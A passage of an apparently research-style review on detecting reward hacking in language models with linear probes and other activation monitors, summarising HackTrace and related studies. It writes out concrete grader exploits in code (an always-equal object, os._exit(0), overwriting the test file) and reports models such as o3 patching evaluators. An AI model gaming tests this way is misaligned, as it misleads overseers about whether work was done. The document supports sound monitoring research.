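# How linearly decodable reward hacking is from a model's internal activations

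## Reward hacking, activations and linear probes

Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without doing the task its designer intended. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Developers train large language models this way on coding problems, usually scoring the model's code by running tests on it. Tests are fast and inexpensive, but they have bugs and gaps, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

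While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that turns one of these lists into a score. If a probe could pick out the cheating answers, developers would have a monitor that takes almost no compute to run, and perhaps also some evidence of what happens inside a model when it cheats. These two uses are easy to confuse, so the terms need careful definition.

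### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score used to train the model. The gold reward is a fuller measure of whether the model did the task, and it is often too slow or expensive to compute at every step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used these terms for learned scoring models, with the gold model standing in for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold reward rose at first and then declined as training moved the model further from its starting point.

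Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the gap a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π (a way of behaving) collects on average under the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it collects under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a switch from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 2 in truth, so the proxy favours the lazier robot. They also proved that, over all randomised policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant. This is a result about what could happen. How often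 training actually goes the wrong way is an empirical matter.

A definition over policies is little help in labelling a single answer, so Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) set thresholds in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. R is the share of tests a program passes in an incomplete, exploitable set (the proxy), and R* is the share it passes in the complete set (the gold tests). They count an answer as a hack if R ≥ 0.8 and R* < 0.1. They put programs that pass the proxy but score between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold tests in a separate class, "narrow-honest", so that partly correct code does not count as cheating. The cut-offs are conventions, but the gap between proxy and gold scores can be wide. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, against the exploitable tests, its proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while its gold pass rate peaked at 0.49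 and then fell to 0.12.

### One task, four submissions

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the grader runs `assert solution([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`. An honest submission sorts the list:

```python
def solution(xs):
    return sorted(xs)
```

A second submission returns an object that compares equal to everything. To evaluate `a == b`, Python calls a method belonging to `a`, so whoever writes `a` can decide the outcome:

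```python
class Same:
    def __eq__(self, anything):
        return True

def solution(xs):
    return Same()
```

Another way through is to stop the program before the test finishes. An exit code of 0 conventionally signals success, and a careless grader takes it at face value. The usual `sys.exit` would fail here, because pytest, a common Python test runner, catches it. The lower-level call below gives pytest no chance to react:

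```python
import os

def solution(xs):
    os._exit(0)
```

Finally, if the model can edit the test file, it can leave the sorting function broken and overwrite the test:

```python
# test.py
print("ALL PASS")
```

A similar exploit adds a configuration file that makes pytest report every failed test as passed. All four submissions earn full proxy reward. A gold evaluator that runs the original tests in a protected process and checks that the answer is a list would pass only the honest submission.

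Models use these hacks in practice. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning in a coding environment that had the equality, early-exit and patched-report holes. The prompt described all three and told the model not to use them. Before training, they confirmed five hacks in 1,995 responses. After 360 training steps, their checker flagged 970. Stronger models use the same tricks even when no one has planted the holes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 replacing the equality operator of a numerical library and patching an evaluator to always return a perfect score. METR, which tests frontier models, counted hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large task suite and in every run of one task from another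 suite.

Researchers disagree on whether a failed exploit counts as reward hacking, and a probe is trained on whichever definition its labels use. Strictly, a failed exploit does not count, because it earned no high score. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACKTRACE* that it should, because an agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has behaved just as badly as one whose exploit succeeds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu search the final answer for known exploit patterns without checking whether the exploit worked. METR also counted it as reward hacking, with some hesitation, when agents wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist.

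### Specification gaming, sycophancy and deception

"Specification gaming" is very nearly a synonym for reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use it for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of their cases, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on another block, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the block over instead. The terms differ, if at all, because a specification can be a plain instruction with no reward attached. METR similarly notes that the models it evaluates receive no reward for their scores, so it uses "reward hacking" for habits that were presumably rewarded in earlier training.

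Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, is reward hacking when a model earns points for agreeing. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat environment in which a model earns 1.0 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for going along with the patient's mistaken guess. Flattery isn't reward hacking when no grader is involved, because there is no reward to hack.

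Deception and reward hacking overlap only partly. Some hacks work by fooling a person. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought the hand had grasped it. The coding exploits above only need to pass a test script, and in METR's transcripts o3 openly explains the shortcut in its code comments. A model can also lie in a conversation that nobody scores, which isn't reward hacking. So a probe for lying may not respond when a model overwrites a test.

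### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it maintains a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update r(x) from the current vector x and adds it, giving x + r(x). The update can also draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at any token depends only on the text so far and can be used for monitoring while the model is still writing.

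Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a 600-token answer produces 21,600 of these vectors, each with 4,096 entries, and researchers have to choose which to use. Jiang and colleagues tried 22 layers, using either the average vector or the last one, from either the whole answer or only its code, for 88 combinations. To find which activations mattered, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, swapped individual activations between a run on a true statement and a run on a false one. They found that the vector over the closing punctuation had a large effect on whether the model labeled the statement true.

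### The linear probe

Given an activation h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They trained the probes separately so that the measurement could not affect the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier that also has a residual stream, probe error on the image labels fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Marks and Tegmark found that simple true and false statements separate along directions in a language model's activation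 space. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one explanation for this separation. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model will predict the next words better if it tracks whether the preceding text is true. They reproduced this process in a one-layer toy model.

The usual way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark favoured a cruder method, the difference-of-means direction w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation on positive examples and μ⁻ the average on negative ones. For example, if two hacks have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two honest answers have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0), then μ⁺ = (4, 2), μ⁻ = (1, 1) and w = (3, 1).

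- The hacks average (4, 2) and the honest answers average (1, 1), so w = (3, 1).
- The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1.5), where w·h = 7.5 + 1.5 = 9. Setting b = −9 puts the boundary there.
- A new answer at (3, 2) scores 9 + 2 − 9 = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. One at (2, 1) scores 6 + 1 − 9 = −2, and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12.

Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version of the probe for new data of the same kind as the training data. It multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the examples spread around their own group's average. On these four points the corrected direction is (10, −4). The second weight has changed sign, although both probes classify all four examples correctly. The individual weights of a working probe are therefore not enough to conclude that a given activation entry represents cheating.

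### Measuring a probe with AUROC

A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest response, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two hacks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest responses scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The hack at 0.9 scores higher than both honest responses, and the hack at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.1. The hack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

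The measure depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but also makes them look slightly better than they are. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example catches one hack, misses the other and raises one false alarm, so it is right half the time. The measure also doesn't account for how rare hacks are. At METR's rate of 0.7%, 10,000 runs would contain 70 hacks. A monitor that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest runs would produce about 69 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

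If some problems are much easier to cheat on than others, a probe can score well by recognising the problem rather than the cheating. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by computing AUROC separately within each problem and averaging the results. Some studies score individual tokens instead of whole responses, and their results are not comparable with whole-response scores.

### Why use such a weak classifier?

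A strong classifier might work out for itself that a piece of code is a cheat, in which case its success would show little about the model. To see from the code alone that the `Same` object is a cheat, a reader has to notice that its equality method always returns true, know that the grader relies on equality, and combine the two facts. A large neural network with access to the activations could recover the code from them and do this reasoning itself. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations and cannot reason in steps, so if it succeeds, most of the reasoning must already have happened inside the model.

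Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as raw hexadecimal digits. The digits carry at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Similarly, later layers of a network put information about the input into a form that is easier to use, without adding any. A linear probe measures how far this process has gone.

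The argument has limits, because some linear separability exists even without training. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random features were enough to reduce probe error from 8% to 2%. A weak classifier can also rely on a superficial cue, such as the presence of `__eq__` in the text. Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem with statements about numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe fitted to one set would label the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the directions agreed.

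A probe's accuracy, however high, also does not show that the model uses the information. Showing that takes an intervention, such as deleting features and checking whether the model's answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

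### Three meanings of "decodable"

The claim that reward hacking is decodable from activations can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that *the response contains a hack*. Once `os._exit(0)` is in the answer, a text search will find it, and it would be surprising if the activations carried no trace of it. A probe that detects this may be a good monitor, especially for exploits that nobody has thought to search for, but it doesn't show whether the model represents its own answer as a hack.

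A stronger claim is that *the model represents the response as a hack*. An example from Beigi and colleagues shows how this differs from the weaker claim. At step 40 of training, their model submitted an always-equal object for a sorting task and reasoned as if this were a correct solution. At step 140, it submitted the same exploit but wrote that it was not solving the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway. A probe for the presence of a hack should fire on both answers, but a probe for recognition should distinguish between them. There is behavioural evidence that some models recognise their hacks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But METR asked after the fact, and the question may have prompted an assessment that o3 had not made while writing.

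The remaining claim is that *a hack is about to come*. To test it, the experimenter has to identify where the cheating starts, because the activation must precede the cheating text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a language model mark the passages in which the monitored model commits to an exploit, separately from those in which it only considers one. On average, the internal state moved towards patterns associated with hacking before the first marked token. However, they used a more complex reader than a linear probe, and an average over many responses does not guarantee a warning in any particular one. Detecting hacks in unfinished answers is a different and easier task. Jiang and colleagues ran their monitor on partial answers and point out that this does not establish detection before the act, since an answer that is three-quarters complete may already contain the exploit.

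The labels largely determine which of these a probe can learn. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) recorded activations from two fine-tuned versions of a model, "hack" and "control". Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels identify which version wrote the text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the version, whether or not a given answer cheats.

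Researchers train an oracle probe on correctly labelled examples of the model's own hacks to estimate the best performance a probe could achieve. They build a label-free probe without such examples, though they may still use labelled sentence pairs or synthetic text from another model.

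## Probes trained on labelled hacks

The easiest test for a linear probe is to train it on many correctly labelled examples of a model's own hacks, then test it on more examples of the same kind. A probe that failed this test would be unlikely to work elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues ran it in October 2026 on 173,561 labelled attempts at programming problems, and their probes did very well. But the results depend heavily on the labels. When they labelled only successful hacks as hacks, most of the probes trained this way did worse than chance at detecting failed hacks.

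### The HackTrace data

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B problems from CodeContests, a public collection of competitive programming tasks. The model has up to three turns per problem. In each turn, it receives the problem and a test file and writes complete files of code. If the tests fail, it gets the result back and can try again. They call the full exchange a trajectory. In the editable setting, the model can rewrite both the test file and its solution. In the read-only setting, it can change only the solution, so cheating mostly means printing the expected outputs or adding special branches for the test inputs. Each problem also has twelve test cases hidden from the model, which serve as the gold tests.

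The prompts permit cheating because Qwen3-8B otherwise rarely cheats when the tests are read-only. An early prompt that said only that the tests were read-only produced no cheating in 160 trajectories, and a later neutral prompt produced cheating in 0.9% of 4,000 trajectories. The final read-only prompt tells the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and adds that printing the expected outputs counts as success. With this prompt, about 22% of the read-only trajectories in the test set contain a shortcut. When the tests are editable, this kind of permission hardly matters, because access to the test file is enough to produce shortcuts. The model took them in 16.3% of trajectories with the capitalised phrase and in 19.5% after Jiang and colleagues deleted it.

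A model that takes a shortcut the prompt allows may not be cheating. The designer's aim is a general solution that passes the hidden tests, and Jiang and colleagues define a shortcut by that aim, whatever the prompt allows. This definition is sensible for a monitor. But if a model represents permitted shortcuts differently from forbidden ones, a probe trained on permitted shortcuts may miss some forbidden ones.

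GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, assigned most of the labels. It sorted 136,900 trajectories into eight categories based on the problem, the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it. A simple rule labelled the other 36,661 honest because they had failed the tests without changing them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 107,035 trajectories from earlier batches and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them. A human annotator, who did not know GPT-5.4's verdicts but used a language model to help read the code, agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample of 305. Five of the nine disagreements were over edits to the test file that the annotator did not regard as shortcuts, so what counts as cheating is still partly a matter of judgement.

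Each trajectory τ has two labels. Let A(τ) mean that the final files contain a shortcut, and G(τ) that the program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Then

attempt(τ) = 1 if A(τ), and 0 otherwise;

success(τ) = 1 if both A(τ) and G(τ), and 0 otherwise.

The two labels differ on failed hacks and on 150 read-only trajectories that pass the hidden tests. Nearly all of these 150 trajectories add branches for the visible inputs to a program that would have worked without those branches.

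Jiang and colleagues trained their probes on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others, so a probe cannot do well by memorising which problems Qwen3-8B tends to cheat on.

### What the probes read

Jiang and colleagues' simplest probe is an ensemble of logistic regressions, one for each of the 88 combinations of layer, tokens and averaging that they tried. It adds up the regressions' scores, which are each a weighted sum of activations, so the ensemble is linear. Another probe, MultiMax, normalises the activations, computes a weighted sum at every token and averages the eight highest results. It is close to linear at each token, but selecting the highest results makes it nonlinear over the whole response.

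In another approach, the experimenters append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the code is finished and fill in the model's answer, "Yes", themselves. They then train linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of this exchange. One version includes the full conversation, and the other includes only the final files under a neutral prompt.

The claim of truthfulness is presumably meant to make the model gather what it has computed about the code into one place, where a simple classifier can find it. The result is not an admission by the model that it hacked, because the classifier learns from the same hack labels as the other probes and could succeed even if the final activation held only a summary of the code.

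### Comparing answers to the same problem

Jiang and colleagues use the within-problem AUROC so that no probe can gain from recognising problems that are easy to cheat on. In symbols, for a probe that gives trajectory τ the score s(τ),

AUC_within = (1/|P|) Σₚ [ Σ φ(s(τ⁺) − s(τ⁻)) / (nₚ⁺ nₚ⁻) ].

The inner sum runs over every pair of a hack τ⁺ and an honest trajectory τ⁻ on problem p, which has nₚ⁺ hacks and nₚ⁻ honest trajectories. The function φ is 1 if the hack has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The fraction in brackets is the ordinary AUROC for problem p. The formula averages it over the set P of problems that have at least one trajectory of each kind, which includes 239 of the 315 problems in the test set.

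For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem and cheats in eight, then makes ten at an easy problem and cheats in one. A probe that only distinguishes the two problems gives every attempt at the hard one a score of 1 and every attempt at the easy one a score of 0. Pooling all 20 attempts gives 9 × 11 = 99 pairs of a hack and an honest attempt. The probe ranks 72 of them correctly, ties on 25 and gets two wrong, for an AUROC of 84.5/99 ≈ 0.85. Within each problem it gives every attempt the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5.

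The HackTrace data has this confound. In the editable-tests setting, the test set contains only 333 successful hacks, and three problems account for 80% of them. A probe trained with the honesty question to detect successful hacks scored 0.976 when trajectories from all problems were pooled, but 0.882 within problems.

The within-problem measure does not control for answer length or turn number. Hacked answers to editable tests tend to be short, so ranking the final turns from shortest to longest gives an AUROC of 0.78 from length alone. Hacks might also cluster in particular turns, but this seems to matter little. When Jiang and colleagues compared only trajectories that ended on the same turn, MultiMax's score fell from 0.987 to 0.984.

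### How well the probes work

MultiMax reaches a within-problem AUROC of 0.987 for attempted hacks, using only activations that Qwen3-8B already computes as it writes. The fully linear ensemble, which uses all 88 classifiers, reaches 0.974. Jiang and colleagues chose that size by cross-validation on the training problems, where every size did almost equally well. The choice was slightly unlucky, because the best 44 classifiers would have scored 0.989 on the test problems, and the best six 0.985.

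Adding 22 features of the final files, such as how many test cases are missing and whether the expected outputs appear literally in the program, raises the score to 0.997. Alone, these features score 0.985, so the activations and the files must lead to partly different mistakes.

The honesty question scores 0.990 with the full conversation and 0.993 with only the files. The question may contribute little, because Jiang and colleagues also ran the finished files through the model again without it, and a linear ensemble trained on those activations scored 0.998. Both methods need another pass through the model, which takes about 30 milliseconds, compared with about 3 for MultiMax and about 8 for the combination with file features.

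The order of these scores is only weak evidence of which probe is better. Jiang and colleagues estimate that about 0.55% of the test trajectories that a rule labelled honest are really hacks. When they flipped that share of the labels at random, the gaps between probes changed by up to 0.006, the same as the difference between 0.987 and 0.993.

The differences are clearer at a fixed false-alarm rate. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest trajectories, the combined detector catches 99% of the shortcuts. MultiMax catches 92% overall but only 71% on editable tests, even though its AUROC there is high, at 0.981.

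### Unprompted hacks and longer tasks

Wong and colleagues trained probes on hacks that Qwen3-4B had learned in reinforcement learning, without being prompted to cheat. The labels came from the programs that check the answers. On held-out responses, AUROC was 0.983 for coding, where the model had learned to overwrite the tests, and 0.911 for sycophancy in medical chat. It was 0.918 for short biographies, where the model had learned to add invented dates and awards because detail earned extra reward, though that test used only 93 responses. These probes contain a small neural network, so the scores do not measure linear decodability, but they are still good evidence that a probe can find hacks the model was not prompted to produce.

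A much cruder probe may need much less data. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used 103 trajectories by Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with corrupted tests. The model could pass these tests only by hacking, which it did in 42 trajectories. Because trajectories ran to as many as 120 turns, one label for each would give little information about where the hack was. Instead, a judge model labelled segments of about a sentence, marking those in which the model hacked and those in which it declined to. Against human labels of hacking, the judge had an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of hacks caught.

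Meek and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction from these segments. They computed one direction for hacking and one for declining, each relative to the rest of the same trajectory, and subtracted the second from the first. Hacking and declining both tend to happen at a decision point, just before the model acts, so a direction that only contrasted hacking with ordinary reasoning would partly detect that a decision was near. The hacking and declining directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated).

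The conclusion that hacking is easy to monitor this way rests on a small sample of 24 trajectories for fitting the direction and eight more for choosing the layer. Some of the segments labelled as hacking only discuss a hack that the model never carries out, so the direction may partly track talk about hacking.

The interventions by Meek and colleagues are more persuasive. When they capped how far the activations could move along the direction, the share of runs with a hack fell from 27% to 3%, over 60 runs. The model's success on the uncorrupted versions of the tasks barely changed, at 77% against 75%. So the direction has some influence on what the model does, but it is less clear that this is because it represents hacking. The declining end of the direction is also associated with finishing a turn, so pushing the activations that way may only make the model more willing to submit a failing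 solution.

### Training on successes only

Jiang and colleagues trained the same readers twice, once on attempted hacks and once on successful ones. The table gives within-problem AUROC on editable tests.

| What the probe reads | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during writing, linear ensemble | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
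| Activations during writing, MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Activations from rereading the files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Honesty question after the files | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

Probes trained on attempted hacks detect attempts with scores of 0.962 to 0.998, while probes trained on successful hacks score 0.133 to 0.650 on the same attempts. A score of 0.133 is so far below chance that the probe must be separating attempts from honest trajectories but in the wrong direction, ranking the honest trajectory higher about 87% of the time.

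The training data explains most of this. On editable tests, Qwen3-8B attempted 11,003 hacks in the training set, and only 294 succeeded. The success label therefore puts 97% of these attempts in the same class as honest work, and a probe trained on it learns that a gutted test file usually indicates honest work. Nearly all the successful hacks also come from the read-only setting, where the model cannot tamper with tests, so the probe sees few examples of successful tampering.

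To test whether a shortage of examples was the problem, Jiang and colleagues trained new probes on editable tests alone, one kind on attempts and the other on successes, with 294 positive examples for each. The probes trained on attempts still scored 0.94 from the activations during writing and 0.99 with the honesty question, while those trained on successes scored 0.44 and 0.18, a gap too large for the shortage to explain.

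The success-trained probes separated successful hacks from honest passes reasonably well, scoring 0.85 and 0.93, but separated failed hacks from honest failures poorly, scoring 0.47 and 0.16. Removing the failed hacks from the training data raised these low scores to only 0.55 and 0.64, so mislabelled examples do not fully explain them.

Some of the rest of the reversal may arise because the probe responds to whether a program looks like one that passes. A probe trained only to predict whether the visible tests would pass, with no labels for cheating, also ranked hacking attempts below honest work, at 0.35 and 0.13. Many failed attempts consist of an emptied test file and no solution, which has little in common with a passing program. Using the actual test result as the score gives 0.43, so the higher failure rate of hacking attempts doesn't fully explain the reversal.

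Jiang and colleagues also produced a version of this effect by accident. They initially labelled as honest thousands of trajectories in which the model emptied the test file without offering a solution. Probes trained on those labels ranked such trajectories below honest failures, with scores of 0.16 for the linear ensemble and 0.20 for the honesty question. After they corrected the labels and retrained the probes, the scores rose to at least 0.99.

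Training on the success label does less damage where most attempts succeed. On read-only tests, that label is wrong for only about 21% of the training attempts. Using it there lowered the linear ensemble's score on failed attempts from 0.990 to 0.840 and hardly affected MultiMax. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on editable tests, activation probes trained on successes scored 0.45 to 0.57 at ranking attempts, which is close to chance rather than well below it.

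Labelling hacks by whether they succeed is appealing because much of the work can be automated by running the visible and hidden tests and looking for a gap between the results. Beigi and colleagues use a label of this kind, with thresholds that pick out a high proxy score and a low gold score. Such a label is a reasonable way to measure how much reward a model gains by cheating, but anyone who trains a probe on it should check separately how the probe handles hacks that fail.

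### Labels that identify the model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the "hack" version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game the evaluation of harmless tasks, and the "control" version on general instructions. Both versions then answered the same prompts, and the labels record only which version wrote the text.

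They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the last four layers to turn activations into features, compressed the features and fitted a logistic regression. At each token this gives an estimated probability that the hack version is writing. The monitor averages the estimates over tokens and layers and raises an alarm at 0.5. To test it, they fine-tuned further versions on mixtures of the two datasets, which the monitor had never encountered, and compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. These are the F1 scores without written reasoning:

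| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

The classifier's good scores may come from recognising which version of the model it is reading. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the model's activations at every token. On identical text, the control version has activation h and the hack version has h + δ. A linear probe with weights w = δ then scores them δ·h and δ·h + |δ|², so the hack version always scores higher by |δ|², even on text unrelated to hacking. Averaging activations over a long answer makes this problem worse, because much of the variation in h cancels out while δ remains.

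Fine-tuning does leave traces of this sort. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary web text. The average difference in activations over the first few tokens was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had been trained on documents about baking cakes. When the experimenters asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added this difference to its activations, it began writing about cake-baking methods. None of the 33 models had learned to hack a reward, so the evidence bears only indirectly on Wilhelm and colleagues' work.

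In the same experiments, mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning removed most of the trace. This is some evidence in the monitor's favour, because the mixed versions were also trained on general instructions. A monitor that relied on the trace alone should struggle to find hacks when only 5% of the training data contained them.

A monitor that only recognised which version of a model wrote an answer could still get a high F1 score, because it would give nearly every answer from that version the same verdict. If 90% of the answers were hacks, always answering "hack" would give an F1 score of 0.95. The monitor scored 1.000 on the control version of all three models. That version presumably has few or no hacks, so the score seems to count correct verdicts of "honest" too. Always answering "honest" would then score well on a version that rarely hacks. A better test would check whether the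 monitor ranks hacked answers above honest ones when both come from the same version and answer the same prompt.

Wong and colleagues' probe may have a milder form of this problem. Their labels describe individual answers, but those answers come from the model before reinforcement learning and from three trained copies that had learned to hack. Most of the hacks probably come from the copies, so the probe could identify hacks partly by detecting signs of training. The HackTrace test does not have this weakness, because one unchanged model wrote every trajectory.

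### False alarms when hacks are rare

About a fifth of the trajectories in the HackTrace test set are shortcuts. At that rate, a detector that catches 99% of them and flags 1% of honest trajectories raises about 24 correct alarms for every false one. Under the neutral read-only prompt only 0.9% were shortcuts, close to METR's 0.7% for o3, and false alarms would again outnumber correct ones. Out of 100,000 trajectories:

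- 900 would be hacks, and the detector would catch 891.
- 99,100 would be honest, and the detector would flag 991 of them.

If p is the share of hacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is small, this share depends far more on f than on the last few points of recall. At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined detector's recall on the test set was 92%. On the same 100,000 trajectories, it would raise about 826 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The developer would miss 65 more hacks but have almost 900 fewer false alarms to investigate.

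These sums are only illustrative, because the 0.9% comes from the neutral prompt, while the recall and false-positive rates come from prompts that permit cheating. Jiang and colleagues also applied their activation probes to the neutral trajectories, keeping the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest work in the main test. The probes flagged 0.1 to 0.4% of the honest trajectories and caught 70 to 87% of the shortcuts, of which there were only 37. Both results are lower than the rates used in these sums. When the tests were editable and the phrase about any means was removed from the prompt, the same threshold flagged 1.5 to 3% of honest trajectories. A threshold set under one prompt can therefore give several times more or fewer false alarms under another, so a developer would need to set it again on trajectories from the prompts actually in use.

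## Probes built without labelled examples of the model's own hacks

Developers can train an oracle probe only after a model has begun to hack and someone has found the hacks. Wong and colleagues, for example, collected five answers to each of 704 coding problems from each of their three hacking models, up to 10,560 answers for a checker to label. A developer who wants a monitor in place before the next round of training has no such answers yet.

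Another problem, raised by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, is that a detector that could label a model's hacks reliably, and with little enough compute to run all the time, would already be the monitor the developer wanted. This objection is weaker when the labels come from something accurate but slow, such as a full set of tests, because a probe trained on them would still save a lot of compute. However, even the best tests can only label hacks that have already happened.

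Label-free probes avoid this. They differ mostly in how much the developer must know about the hacks in advance. The table lists them roughly from most to least supervision.

| Source of the probe | What someone has to label | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic hacks | Passages of invented text that use an exploit | The exploits |
| References to a rule | Sentences in which the model cites a rule against hacking | A rule to put in the prompt |
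| Contrasting sentences | Which sentence of each pair describes a shortcut | What a shortcut is in general |
| Contrast-consistent search | Only which end of the scale means "yes" | A yes-or-no question to ask |
| Clusters | Nothing, until the clusters need names | How to recognise a hack on seeing one |

The labels in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* are an intermediate case. Training the monitor didn't require anyone to judge individual answers, but it did require first fine-tuning a model to hack.

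### Synthetic hacks

The most thorough test of a label-free probe dates from November 2026. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted a monitor for the hacking version of GPT-OSS-20B that they could have built before that version existed, so they trained the probe using only the original model, which almost never hacks, and text written by a different model.

Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the text. For each programming problem, it produced reasoning and an answer, following instructions to use an exploit, consider one and reject it, or solve the problem without mentioning exploits. This gave 534 hacks, 247 rejected hacks and 254 plain solutions. Without the rejected hacks, a probe could do well by responding to any mention of an exploit. The instructions also varied which exploit came up, how early it came up and the reason for rejecting it.

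Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran these texts through the original model, without having it write any hacks itself, and recorded its activations after the eleventh layer. They therefore trained the monitor on Claude's text and the original model's activations, but tested it on text and activations from the later model, which reinforcement learning had altered.

The preparation was not completely blind, because the people who designed Claude's instructions had read some of the later model's responses and chose the rule for flagging whole responses partly from its outputs. The synthetic hacks were also shorter than the honest texts, with a median of 805 words against about 1,080, so a classifier of whole responses could have distinguished them partly by length.

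Their monitor, Representational Effective Theory (RET), is more complex than a linear probe. A small neural network f, the encoder, reads the activations h₁, …, h_t up to the current token and compresses them into a list of 128 numbers, z_t, called the macrostate. Another network, T, tries to predict the next macrostate from the current one. The prediction loss is the average size of its error:

L_pred = average over t of ‖T(z_t) − f̄(h₁, …, h_{t+1})‖₁,

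where f̄ is a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly during training. The slow copy makes it harder for the encoder to achieve perfect predictions by giving every token the same macrostate.

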